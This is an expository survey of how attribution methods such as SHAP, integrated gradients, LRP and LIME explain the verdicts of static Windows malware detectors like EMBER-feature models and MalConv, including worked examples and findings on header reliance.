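# Feature attribution and explanation studies of static malware detectors

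## What does a static malware detector see, and what does it mean to explain its verdict?

A static malware detector labels a file malicious or benign from its contents, without running it. Antivirus products rely on such detectors because they can block a program before it starts. The detectors that researchers study today are mostly machine-learning models. A model takes in a file, or a list of measurements of the file, and returns a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. The score doesn't show why the model produced it, so researchers have borrowed attribution methods from other branches of machine learning. These methods divide the score among the inputs, giving each byte or measurement a number for how far it pushed the score towards "malicious" or "benign".

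Readers need to know what the bytes are for to make sense of such numbers. Most of the evidence concerns Windows programs, whose file format is old and contains many obsolete parts. Much of the argument over explanations is about which parts of that format have any effect when a program runs.

### A Windows program from front to back

Windows stores programs in the Portable Executable (PE) format. Applications and shared libraries (DLLs) both use it, and a single bit distinguishes them. A PE file starts with headers, which describe the rest of the file, followed by sections, which hold the program itself.

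Every PE file starts with a tiny MS-DOS program, the DOS stub, which only prints a message that the real program needs Windows. Matt Pietrek wrote in MSDN Magazine in 2002 that only two fields of the stub's header are important: the opening letters MZ and a number that gives the position of the real header later in the file. *Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021), which modelled the loading code of Windows XP, 7 and 10, also describes Windows as using the DOS header only to find the next one. Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program, also leaves a scrambled record of the build tools near the stub, known as the Rich header, which Windows does not use either.

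The COFF header comes next. It gives the processor type, the number of sections, a time stamp and the size of the optional header that follows it. Despite its name, every Windows program needs the optional header. It holds the address of the first instruction to run, the preferred place in memory, the amount of stack to reserve, the linker version and a checksum of the file. According to Microsoft's reference page, *IMAGE_OPTIONAL_HEADER32 structure (winnt.h)*, Windows validates the checksum at load time only for drivers, DLLs that load at boot and DLLs that load into critical system processes. An ordinary application runs even if its checksum is zero or wrong.

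The optional header ends with the data directories, a table of the positions and sizes of structures elsewhere in the file. One entry points to the import table, which lists the functions the program imports from Windows and other libraries, and so gives some idea of what the program can do. Other entries point to exported functions, resources, debugging data and the certificates of the developer's digital signature.

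The section table gives each section's name, size on disk, size in memory and permissions. By convention, .text holds compiled code, .data holds global variables and .rsrc holds resources such as icons and menus. The names are for human readers, and Windows ignores them. For years the Borland linker called its code section CODE.

A section's content rarely fills the space set aside for it on disk. Microsoft requires a section's size on disk to be a multiple of a fixed unit, 512 bytes by default, and the linker pads the rest. In Pietrek's printout for KERNEL32.DLL, a core library of Windows XP, the .text section has 476,760 bytes of content but takes up 477,184 bytes in the file. The last 424 are slack bytes. The program doesn't use them, so they are a convenient place for an attacker to write without breaking it.

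A file may carry extra data, called the overlay, after its last section. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) note in *EXE-Bench*, a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, that the loader does not consider the overlay. But signature certificates usually sit there, and Windows reads them when it checks a signature. An installer can also open its own file and unpack data from the overlay, so a program can depend on bytes that the loader ignores.

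Whether a file is valid also depends on the version of Windows. Nisi and colleagues found that the three Windows versions differ in which malformed files they accept, so an attacker can build a program that runs on one version and fails to load on another.

### Detectors built on engineered features

The older way to give such a file to a model is to let experts choose the measurements. The best-known public set comes from Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, who released features and labels for 1.1 million Windows files, together with the code to compute the features for new ones. (The files themselves stayed private, since copyright law protects most benign software.)

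Their features fall into eight groups, three of which can be computed without knowledge of the PE format. The byte histogram counts how often each of the 256 byte values occurs. The byte-entropy histogram pairs those values with the randomness of the surrounding 2,048 bytes, which highlights compressed or encrypted regions. String statistics cover the number, length and character mix of readable strings, with separate counts for apparent file paths, web addresses, registry keys and the letters MZ, which are a weak sign that the file contains a second program.

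The other five groups come from parsing the file. General information includes the file's size and whether it has a signature or debugging data. Header information includes the time stamp, target machine and linker version. Section information includes each section's name, size and entropy. The last two groups list the imported and exported functions.

A model needs a fixed number of inputs, but a program can import any number of functions. Anderson and Roth therefore use the hashing trick, in which a hash function assigns each library and function name to one of a fixed number of bins, and the model receives the bins. Imports take up 1,280 of the 2,351 values in the original feature vector. Different names can share a bin, so an attribution may highlight an import bin without identifying which function was responsible.

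The feature set has since grown. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) reports that the main change in the second version was a group of features for the data directories, which brought the vector to 2,381 values. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 2,568. This version covers every field of the DOS header, the entries of the Rich header, properties of the signature, and 88 features for errors and warnings that a parsing library raises on odd files. Several of these additions describe parts of the file that Windows never uses.

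The usual model trained on these features is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to individual features, such as whether a section's entropy is above some value, and outputs a small positive or negative number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees. Training builds the trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with default settings and caught about 93% of the malware in their test set while flagging fewer than 0.1% of the benign files.

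### Detectors that read raw bytes

A raw-byte network takes the file's bytes as input instead of measurements computed from the file. The standard example is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) designed in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* to process about two million bytes at once, far more than earlier sequence networks could handle.

The network's first layer replaces each byte value with a short list of numbers, called its embedding, because byte values are labels more than quantities. In program code, 0x74 means "jump if equal" and 0x75 means "jump if not equal", while in text the same two values are the letters t and u, so how close two values are as numbers doesn't show how similar their meanings are. Training adjusts the embeddings until values that work alike for the task lie near each other.

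The network also needs inputs of one fixed length, called its window. It cuts off longer files at the end of the window, so the bytes after that point cannot affect the score. It fills out shorter files with a padding symbol, an artificial 257th value that no real file can contain. The window's length varies between versions. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, used a MalConv with a 1 MB window and an embedding of eight numbers for each byte.

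MalConv next applies 128 convolutional filters. Each filter is a set of weights that produces a high number wherever a stretch of bytes fits the filter's pattern. It covers 500 bytes and moves forward 500 bytes at a time. Each filter also has a "gate", a second set of weights that scales its output up or down. Global max-pooling then keeps only the highest output of each filter, so at most 128 stretches, or 64,000 bytes out of two million, can supply the values that reach the final layers.

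Raff and colleagues chose this design because a PE file's contents can move around without changing what the program does, and because an informative stretch of the file may occur only once, so averaging over the whole file would dilute it. But after pooling, the network retains no record of where in the file a pattern occurred or what came before it.

J. Johns presented a deeper network in a 2017 conference talk. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, studied essentially the same design, which represents each byte as ten numbers and has five convolutional layers, each followed by pooling. The 96 filters in the first layer each cover eleven bytes, enough for a few instructions or part of a function name, and move one byte at a time. Later layers combine these small patterns into larger ones. The extra depth requires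 more memory and training time, and the input window shrinks to the first 100 KB of the file. For a 5 MB installer, that covers the headers and the start of the content, about 2% of the file.

### Packing

Both kinds of detector encounter packed programs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the original code in memory when the program starts. The widely used packer UPX puts the compressed data in a section called UPX1 and creates an empty section, UPX0, for the unpacked program. A static detector can therefore read the restoring routine, the headers and a block of random-looking bytes, but little of the original code. Malware authors pack their files to hinder analysis, but many legitimate developers pack theirs too, so packing alone is weak evidence of malware. Raff and colleagues located the stretches of bytes that drove MalConv's scores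 in 224 files. Among the stretches in UPX1 sections, 697 pushed the score towards malicious and 596 towards benign. They took this as a sign, though not confirmation, that the network had not simply learned to treat packed files as malicious.

### What an attribution describes

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input moved the detector's score, and in which direction, relative to a starting point. The two main methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, define that starting point differently. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference file to the real one. Perasso and colleagues use an empty file made entirely of padding symbols as the reference. SHAP compares the score when some features are known with the score when they are unknown, so it needs a rule for what "unknown" means. A different reference or rule can change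 the attributions even if the detector and the file stay the same.

Explaining a single verdict is called local explanation. Coull and Gardner applied a version of SHAP to a copy of the WannaCry worm and matched the bytes with the highest values to the file structures containing them. In two of their three trained networks, a checksum field set to zero pushed the score towards malware. In the third, trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network so that it relies less on any one pattern), a non-zero checksum was instead evidence for the benign class. The architecture was otherwise the same. An attribution therefore describes how one trained model treats one file, and a retrained model may treat that file differently.

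Global explanation summarises many verdicts. This is fairly simple with engineered features, because column 700 of the vector has the same meaning in every file. Raw bytes are harder to pool, because the byte at offset 5,000 may belong to code in one program and to an icon in the next. Perasso and colleagues therefore sort the bytes of each file into regions, such as the DOS header or the code section, compute each region's share of the total squared attribution, and average the shares over 210 malicious and 210 benign files. Squaring removes the sign, so these averages show how strongly a region influenced the verdicts, but not whether it pushed them towards malicious or benign. Averaging also makes a feature that decides one verdict in fifty look negligible, even though it fully explains that verdict.

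Neither kind of explanation shows what makes a program malicious. A program is malicious because of what it does, such as encrypting somebody's documents or recording their keystrokes, but a detector needs only features that correlate with the label. For example, Windows doesn't check the checksum field in ordinary applications, and Coull and Gardner point out that a zero there is not inherently malicious. A zero still helps the detector because a large fraction of malware has incorrect checksums. Coull and Gardner suspect that their networks used the Rich header in a similar way, since its presence indicates Microsoft's linker and a fair amount of malware is built with other tools. An attribution that highlights these fields may describe the model accurately. Perasso and colleagues would count reliance on the DOS header, slack bytes or overlay as spurious, whereas Coull and Gardner regard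 the checksum and linker signals as ones an expert would have picked.

The labels are another step removed from behaviour. In the first EMBER dataset, a file was labelled malicious if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and benign if none had. Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively easy.

### Why test accuracy leaves the question open

Suppose every malicious file in a collection has a zero checksum and every benign file has a correct one. A detector that uses only the checksum and one that identifies malicious behavior from the code will both score 100% on a test set from that collection. The score can't distinguish the two detectors, even with a larger test set from the same source.

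Real collections contain milder versions of this. Many researchers took their benign files from a clean installation of Windows and their malware from a public archive. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such data learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". These models failed on files that an antivirus company had gathered from real machines, while models trained on the company's files also worked on the public ones. Their results also show that accuracy is a poor guide to the evidence a model uses. On the public test files, an earlier network that read only the PE header reached 90.8% accuracy, slightly above the 88.1% of MalConv, which read the whole file. On the company's files, the header network reached 83.7% and MalConv 89.6%.

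Harder test files have a similar effect. Joyce and colleagues collected malware that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had initially detected. On the ordinary test set, their detector for Windows files had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.998 (1 is perfect). When they replaced the ordinary malware with the evasive malware, it fell to 0.635. Part of that drop occurred because malware made up less than 2% of the second test set, and precision tends to be lower when malware is rare. But the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random malicious file outscores a random benign one, does not depend on the proportion of malware, and it also fell, from 0.998 to 0.966. Models with similar initial scores can also perform differently on newer files. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same data and tested them on files collected five years later.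 Some deep networks had initially performed about as well as the feature-based models, but most of them declined more.

A new test set can show that a detector relied on something fragile without showing what it was. The Adobe Malware Classifier, a decision tree over seven features, is an example. Most of its benign training files came from Windows, and critics suspected that it had learned to distinguish Windows components from everything else. When Anderson and Roth ran it on the EMBER test set, it flagged 53% of the benign files as malware. The critics may have been right, or the training data may have been out of date. Anderson and Roth left open which it was.

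## How do SHAP, integrated gradients and related methods divide up a score?

Suppose a detector gives a file a score of 0.9, while the average file scores 0.2. An attribution method divides the difference of 0.7 among the file's features. This would be easy if the detector added up one number per feature, but detectors combine features. A zero checksum may count for more in a compressed file than in an ordinary one, so it isn't obvious which feature should get the credit for the combined effect. The methods differ mainly in how they divide that credit and in the starting point they measure from.

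### Shapley values

SHAP divides a score among the features using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the rule to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, with the features as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

The rule requires, for every subset of the features, the score the detector would give if it had only those features. For example, an invented detector uses two features, a file's entropy and its checksum. It gives a score of 0.2 with neither feature, 0.6 given only that the entropy is high, 0.4 given only that the checksum is zero, and 0.9 given both.

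The features can be revealed one at a time, in either order. If entropy comes first, it raises the score by 0.4, and the checksum then adds 0.3. If the checksum comes first, it adds 0.2, and entropy then adds 0.5. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contributions across both. Entropy gets (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45 and the checksum gets (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25, which add up to the 0.7. The two features add 0.4 and 0.2 on their own, and the Shapley value evenly splits the further 0.1 that appears only when both are known.

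With $d$ features, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. The difference in the large brackets is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

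Lundberg and Lee justify this formula by showing that no other additive method has three properties at once. Local accuracy means that the credits and the starting score add up to the detector's actual score. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a detector changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, the feature's credit doesn't fall. The theorem is sound, but it takes $v$ as given, so someone must still decide what score the detector would give a file when only some of its features are known.

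The number of subsets also creates a practical problem. Two features have four subsets, but the 2,381 features of the second EMBER version have $2^{2381}$, a number with 717 digits. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Larger feature sets therefore need shortcuts.

### What "unknown" means

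A trained detector needs a number for every feature, so SHAP has to fill in the unknown ones. The value function is the rule for doing this, and two versions are common.

The two-feature detector can show the difference. Suppose it has a background collection of 44 files, of four kinds:

| Entropy | Checksum | Number of files | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | zero | 3 | 0.9 |
| high | not zero | 1 | 0.5 |
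| ordinary | zero | 8 | 0.35 |
| ordinary | not zero | 32 | 0.0875 |

The average score is 0.2. The file to explain has high entropy and a zero checksum.

The interventional value function keeps the known features and copies the unknown ones from background files, whether or not the mixture makes sense:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $x_S$ is the known part of the file and $Z_{\bar S}$ is the rest, taken from a random background file. To find the score when only high entropy is known, we combine high entropy with each of the 44 checksums. Eleven of them are zero and 33 are not, so the average score is (11 × 0.9 + 33 × 0.5) / 44 = 0.6. The same procedure gives 0.4 when only the checksum is known. Both scores match the example above, so the interventional credits are 0.45 for high entropy and 0.25 for the checksum.

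The conditional value function averages only over files that match the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Only four background files have high entropy, and three of those have a zero checksum. Their average score is 0.8, not 0.6, because a file with high entropy now probably has a zero checksum too. The eleven files with a zero checksum average 0.5. Working through the two orders again gives entropy 0.50 and the checksum 0.20. The detector, the file and the total are the same as before.

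Interventional and conditional SHAP agree if the features are statistically independent, but the features of real programs are not. Sarpong and Commey recount a dispute over which version is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version runs the model on feature combinations that never occur in real data. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) criticize both versions in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* They argue that interventional SHAP tests the detector on feature vectors that no executable would have, and that conditional SHAP can credit features that the detector never uses.

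The interventional version seems the more natural choice if the question is only what a given detector computes, because it changes the detector's inputs and records the effect on its output. It's also the version people usually compute. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but a conditional average over hundreds of features is very hard to estimate. They proposed approximating it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version.

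Some studies use a cruder rule and replace every unknown feature with a fixed value. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes SHAP as setting random entries of the input to 0. In an Android detector whose features record whether an app requests a certain permission, this treats an unknown permission as one the app does not request. Charts labelled "SHAP" can therefore come from different calculations.

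### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP works with any detector, because it only needs to run it. It draws random subsets of features, treats the rest as unknown and records the scores. It then fits the linear formula

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

to those scores, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is known and 0 if not. The fitted coefficients are the credits. The fit does not treat all subsets equally. A subset with $k$ known features gets the weight

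$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

With four features, this gives subsets of one or three features a weight of 1/4 and subsets of two a weight of 1/8. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which in practice means the formula must match their scores exactly.

In the two-feature example, the constraints fix $\phi_0$ at 0.2 and the sum of the two credits at 0.7. The scores for the single features would give credits of 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.1 less than the required 0.7. The best fit splits the shortfall evenly, giving credits of 0.45 and 0.25. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression's coefficients are always the Shapley values if it includes every subset. With thousands of features, KernelSHAP can include only a tiny random sample of subsets, so a second run on the same file returns somewhat different credits.

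TreeSHAP is the usual method for detectors built from decision trees, and it has no such randomness. An ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so TreeSHAP can compute the credits for each tree separately and add them. Only the features tested on the path to a leaf affect whether a file reaches it, and a path tests perhaps a dozen features rather than thousands. The algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) tracks what proportion of all feature subsets would end up in each leaf as it moves down the tree. Its running time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, instead of doubling with every added feature. The credits normally add up to the trees' raw total, which for a classifier is on a log-odds scale, so a credit of 0.5 doesn't mean 50 percentage points.

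TreeSHAP has two variants. The interventional variant uses a set of background files and computes exactly the credits that the interventional value function implies for that set. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. The algorithm compares the explained file with one background file at a time and considers each leaf separately. At some splits on the path to a leaf, only the explained file would stay on the path, and at others only the background file would. A mixture of the two files reaches the leaf only if it takes the features tested at the first kind of split from the explained file and those tested at the second kind from the background file. Only one combination of these features reaches the leaf, so the algorithm doesn't need to try the others.

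TreeSHAP's credits are exact only for the chosen sample of background files, and a different sample would give slightly different credits. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that TreeSHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background files because the method becomes slow with more.

The path-dependent variant needs no background files. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch the file would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training files that went each way. It was meant to estimate the conditional version, but Filom and colleagues showed that in general it converges to neither value function, however large the dataset. They also constructed two trees whose scores match on every file, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features differently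 for each tree.

The 44 files can reproduce the effect. Suppose the detector is a single tree that tests entropy first and the checksum second. If only entropy is known, the algorithm follows the high-entropy branch, where three of the four training files have a zero checksum, and gets 0.8. If only the checksum is known, it averages over both sides of the entropy split, weighted by the number of training files on each side (four of the 44 are on the high-entropy side), and gets 0.4. If the tree is rebuilt with the checksum at the top, every file still gets the same score, but the value with only entropy known becomes 0.6 and the value with only the checksum known becomes 0.5.

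| Rule for unknown features | Only entropy known | Only checksum known | Credit for entropy | Credit for checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Path-dependent, entropy tested first | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, checksum tested first | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In the third row, entropy gets nearly four times as much credit as the checksum, while in the fourth it gets a third more than the checksum. The difference comes only from the order in which training happened to arrange the tests, not from the detector's behaviour.

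### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a different approach, because they have gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. (A tree ensemble's score moves in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and of no use.)

The simplest method is to take the gradient at the file itself and read a large value as importance. This fails when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

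$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input no credit, even though the input is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. A detector that is already certain of its verdict is in the same position. Small changes to any single feature make no difference, and the features that produced the certainty look irrelevant.

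Their remedy is to measure the gradient along the whole way from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual one. For a baseline $x'$ and an input $x$, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the credit is 1, which equals the full change in the output.

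Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

The example comes to 0.8 with five points and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the credits add up to the difference in score and using more points if they don't.

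That check relies on completeness, the property that the credits sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Completeness holds because the score change on each small step along the line is the sum of each feature's gradient times its movement, and these changes add up to the total. It implies a weaker property called sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets some credit. Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the example shows. Sundararajan and colleagues' other basic requirement is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that return the same score for every input should get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Integrated gradients meets it because gradients depend only on the function. Path-dependent TreeSHAP fails the equivalent test for trees.

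These axioms still allow more than one answer. Any route from the baseline to the input gives credits that add up to the right total, but different routes can divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values also treat them alike, by averaging over many routes that switch one feature at a time, but can give different credits from integrated gradients. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), $x_1$ is always the smaller number along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the function stays at 0 until both features have been switched. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

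### From bytes to file regions

The integrated gradients formula doesn't work directly on raw bytes. The padding symbol is 256 and the byte 0x74 is 116, but their midpoint, 186, is a byte with no relation to either. The network's first layer also has no gradient with respect to the byte's value, because it looks up the byte's embedding in a table.

Researchers therefore start from the output of the embedding layer. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to a MalConv with a 1 MB window, whose embedding layer turns each byte into eight numbers. The method follows a straight line from the baseline's embeddings to the file's. The points in between do not correspond to any bytes, so the network was not trained on anything like them. Sarpong and Commey list this as a general weakness of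 straight-line paths, and it is similar to the complaint about interventional SHAP.

MalConv's max-pooling also makes the gradient at any point on the line zero for every byte outside the stretches that gave the filters their highest outputs. These stretches can differ from point to point, so more than 128 of them may get some credit over the whole line, but most bytes of a large file are likely to get little or none.

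The result is eight credits per byte, which have to be combined. Coull and Gardner add them up, which preserves completeness. Demetrio and colleagues take the mean, so every credit is eight times smaller. This doesn't affect comparisons between bytes, but it would make a check of the total fail.

A million signed numbers are still hard to read, so the studies group them. Demetrio and colleagues add up the credits within each part of the file, such as the COFF header or the code section, then divide each total by the sum of the totals' absolute values to get percentages. Coull and Gardner merge neighbouring bytes whose credits have the same sign into a segment, report its total, and look up what it contains. A segment can be as short as a single field, so an analyst can tell that a checksum mattered, not just that something in the header did. But segment boundaries depend on the signs of the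 credits and can cut across the structure of the file.

The way credits are combined within each region can reverse the ranking of regions. Suppose one region contains two bytes with credits of +5 and −4, and another contains a single byte with +2. Adding the signed credits gives totals of 1 and 2, so the second region gets two-thirds of the combined total. Perasso and colleagues squared the credits to calculate their regional shares, which here would give the first region 41 out of 45, or 91%. Only the signed sum takes the direction of the credits into account. Neither method corrects for size, so a code section of 400,000 bytes can outweigh a 64-byte DOS header through many tiny credits.

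### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients divides up the difference between a file's score and the score of a baseline, so the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ has changed.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to contain no signal and have a score near zero. For photographs they use a black image, but an executable has no obvious counterpart. Demetrio and colleagues considered a file filled with zero bytes and the all-padding empty file that Perasso and colleagues later used. MalConv gave the all-zero file a malware score of 20%, while the empty file produced no response, so Demetrio and colleagues chose the empty file.

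The choice of baseline also determines which bytes can receive credit, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is zero wherever the file and the baseline agree. With an all-zero baseline, no zero byte in the file can receive credit, including most of the slack between sections, which linkers usually fill with zeros. With the empty file as baseline, zero bytes can receive credit, and only the padding after the end of the file cannot. Each byte is then compared with the absence of any byte, so its credit includes whatever the file's length contributes to the score. Heavy weight on zero-filled slack is therefore relative to an empty file, and a study with an all-zero baseline could not have found it.

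One way to avoid picking a single baseline is to use many. GradientSHAP draws a background file $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the line from it to the explained file, takes the gradient there, and repeats. The credit is the average

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP with 4,000 background files, half of them malicious, and 1,000 random draws per explanation. Their credits are therefore relative to a mixed population of real programs, not an empty file, and a zero-valued byte gets credit only to the extent that other programs have different values in the same place. Like KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP relies on random sampling. It also only approximates Shapley values, because it moves all the features together along a line instead of switching them one by one. Where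 Coull and Gardner's results differ from those of Demetrio and colleagues, the difference may come from the networks or the baselines.

### Maps, relevance and stand-in models

Class activation maps divide up a score using the last layers of a convolutional network. In the original design, the network averages each filter's output over all positions, multiplies the averages by weights and adds them up, so each position's share of the sum can be calculated directly. MalConv keeps each filter's maximum instead of its average, so the map assigns a filter's whole contribution to the one stretch that produced the maximum and none to the rest of the file. Because MalConv has another layer after the pooling, the map uses the gradient of the score in place of the fixed weights. The method takes little compute and closely follows which stretches the network selects. However, each stretch is 500 bytes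 long, enough to hold a whole section table, and the map doesn't show which of those bytes mattered.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. If they contributed 2 and −1.9, the contributions sum to only 0.1, so the inputs receive 12 and −11.4. The common ε-rule reduces such extreme values by adding a small constant to that sum.

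LRP doesn't satisfy implementation invariance in general, though sources disagree on this. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample in which LRP returns different attributions for two networks with identical outputs, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats their conclusion. Sarpong and Commey's table, however, lists the standard LRP rules as satisfying the property.

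LIME ignores the inside of the detector. It makes many altered copies of the input, typically by setting random features to zero, and scores them. It then fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. KernelSHAP does nearly the same thing, and the only essential difference is the weighting, which affects the result. In the two-feature example, suppose LIME gives the complete file a weight of 1, a file with one feature removed ½, and a file with both removed ¼. The fitted credits are then about 0.47 and 0.27, which add up to 0.73 instead of 0.7. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement and generally break local accuracy or consistency.

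LEMNA was designed for security applications. Its starting point is that one straight line may describe a detector poorly even in a small neighbourhood, so it fits a weighted mixture of $K$ linear models:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\,(\beta_j \cdot x + \varepsilon_j)$$

The $\pi_j$ are the mixture weights, the $\varepsilon_j$ are random noise, and the coefficients $\beta_j$ serve as the explanation. Warnecke and colleagues tested LEMNA against LIME, SHAP, LRP, integrated gradients and plain gradients on Android, PDF and source-code detectors and found large differences in quality.

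A surrogate tree approximates the whole detector instead of explaining one verdict. TRUSTEE, a tool from network security, labels a dataset with the detector's verdicts and trains a decision tree to reproduce them. It then adds cases on which the tree and the detector disagree to the training sample, trains again, and finally prunes the tree until it is small enough for a person to read. The result is a set of rules such as "if the checksum is zero and the entropy is above 7, then malicious", with no feature credits to add up and no baseline to choose. The tree's rate of agreement with the detector is easy to measure, but a high rate doesn't show that they use the same features. If two features nearly always occur together, a tree that tests one can agree on almost every file with a detector that uses the other.

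## Do raw-byte detectors decide from the file header?

MalConv's designers wanted it to learn from the whole program, and a raw-byte network can in principle use anything within its window. Since 2017, researchers have used activation maps, integrated gradients and SHAP to find which parts of the file such networks use in practice. In the three main studies, the header influences the network's decision far more than its size would suggest. Their findings differ on how much the rest of the file contributes, and on whether a network that relies on the header has learned anything sensible.

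### What a network can do with 328 bytes

The header-only network that slightly outscored MalConv on public test files comes from *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas, 2017), which appeared shortly before MalConv. The network's input is 328 bytes per program, consisting of the 64-byte DOS header and 264 bytes that hold the COFF and optional headers. It includes no code or names of imported functions.

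They trained it on 400,000 files from an antivirus company, half of them malicious. It reached 90.8% accuracy on the public test files, 83.7% on the company's own test files and 89.9% on a third, malware-only collection. For comparison, they used a parsing library to turn the same bytes into 115 named fields and trained two kinds of decision-tree ensemble on those. The best tree result was 86.4% on the public files and 82.3% on the company's files. The network did slightly better than the trees, even though it was given no description of the format.

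The header network's lead in accuracy over MalConv on the public files probably comes from where the two models' thresholds happened to fall. MalConv ranked the same files slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.985 against 0.977. The header network's accuracy on those files varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next, while its AUC hardly changed. Its accuracy after the worst pass was 54.1%, but rescaling its output using 20 labelled public files raised that to 93.3%. On the company's files, MalConv was ahead in both accuracy and AUC, so the rest of the file adds some useful information.

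The same study shows that headers can mislead a detector. A random forest trained on Windows components and public malware reached 99.5% on test files from the same sources but 71.5% on the company's files. The model could learn where the files came from using only a few hundred bytes of header.

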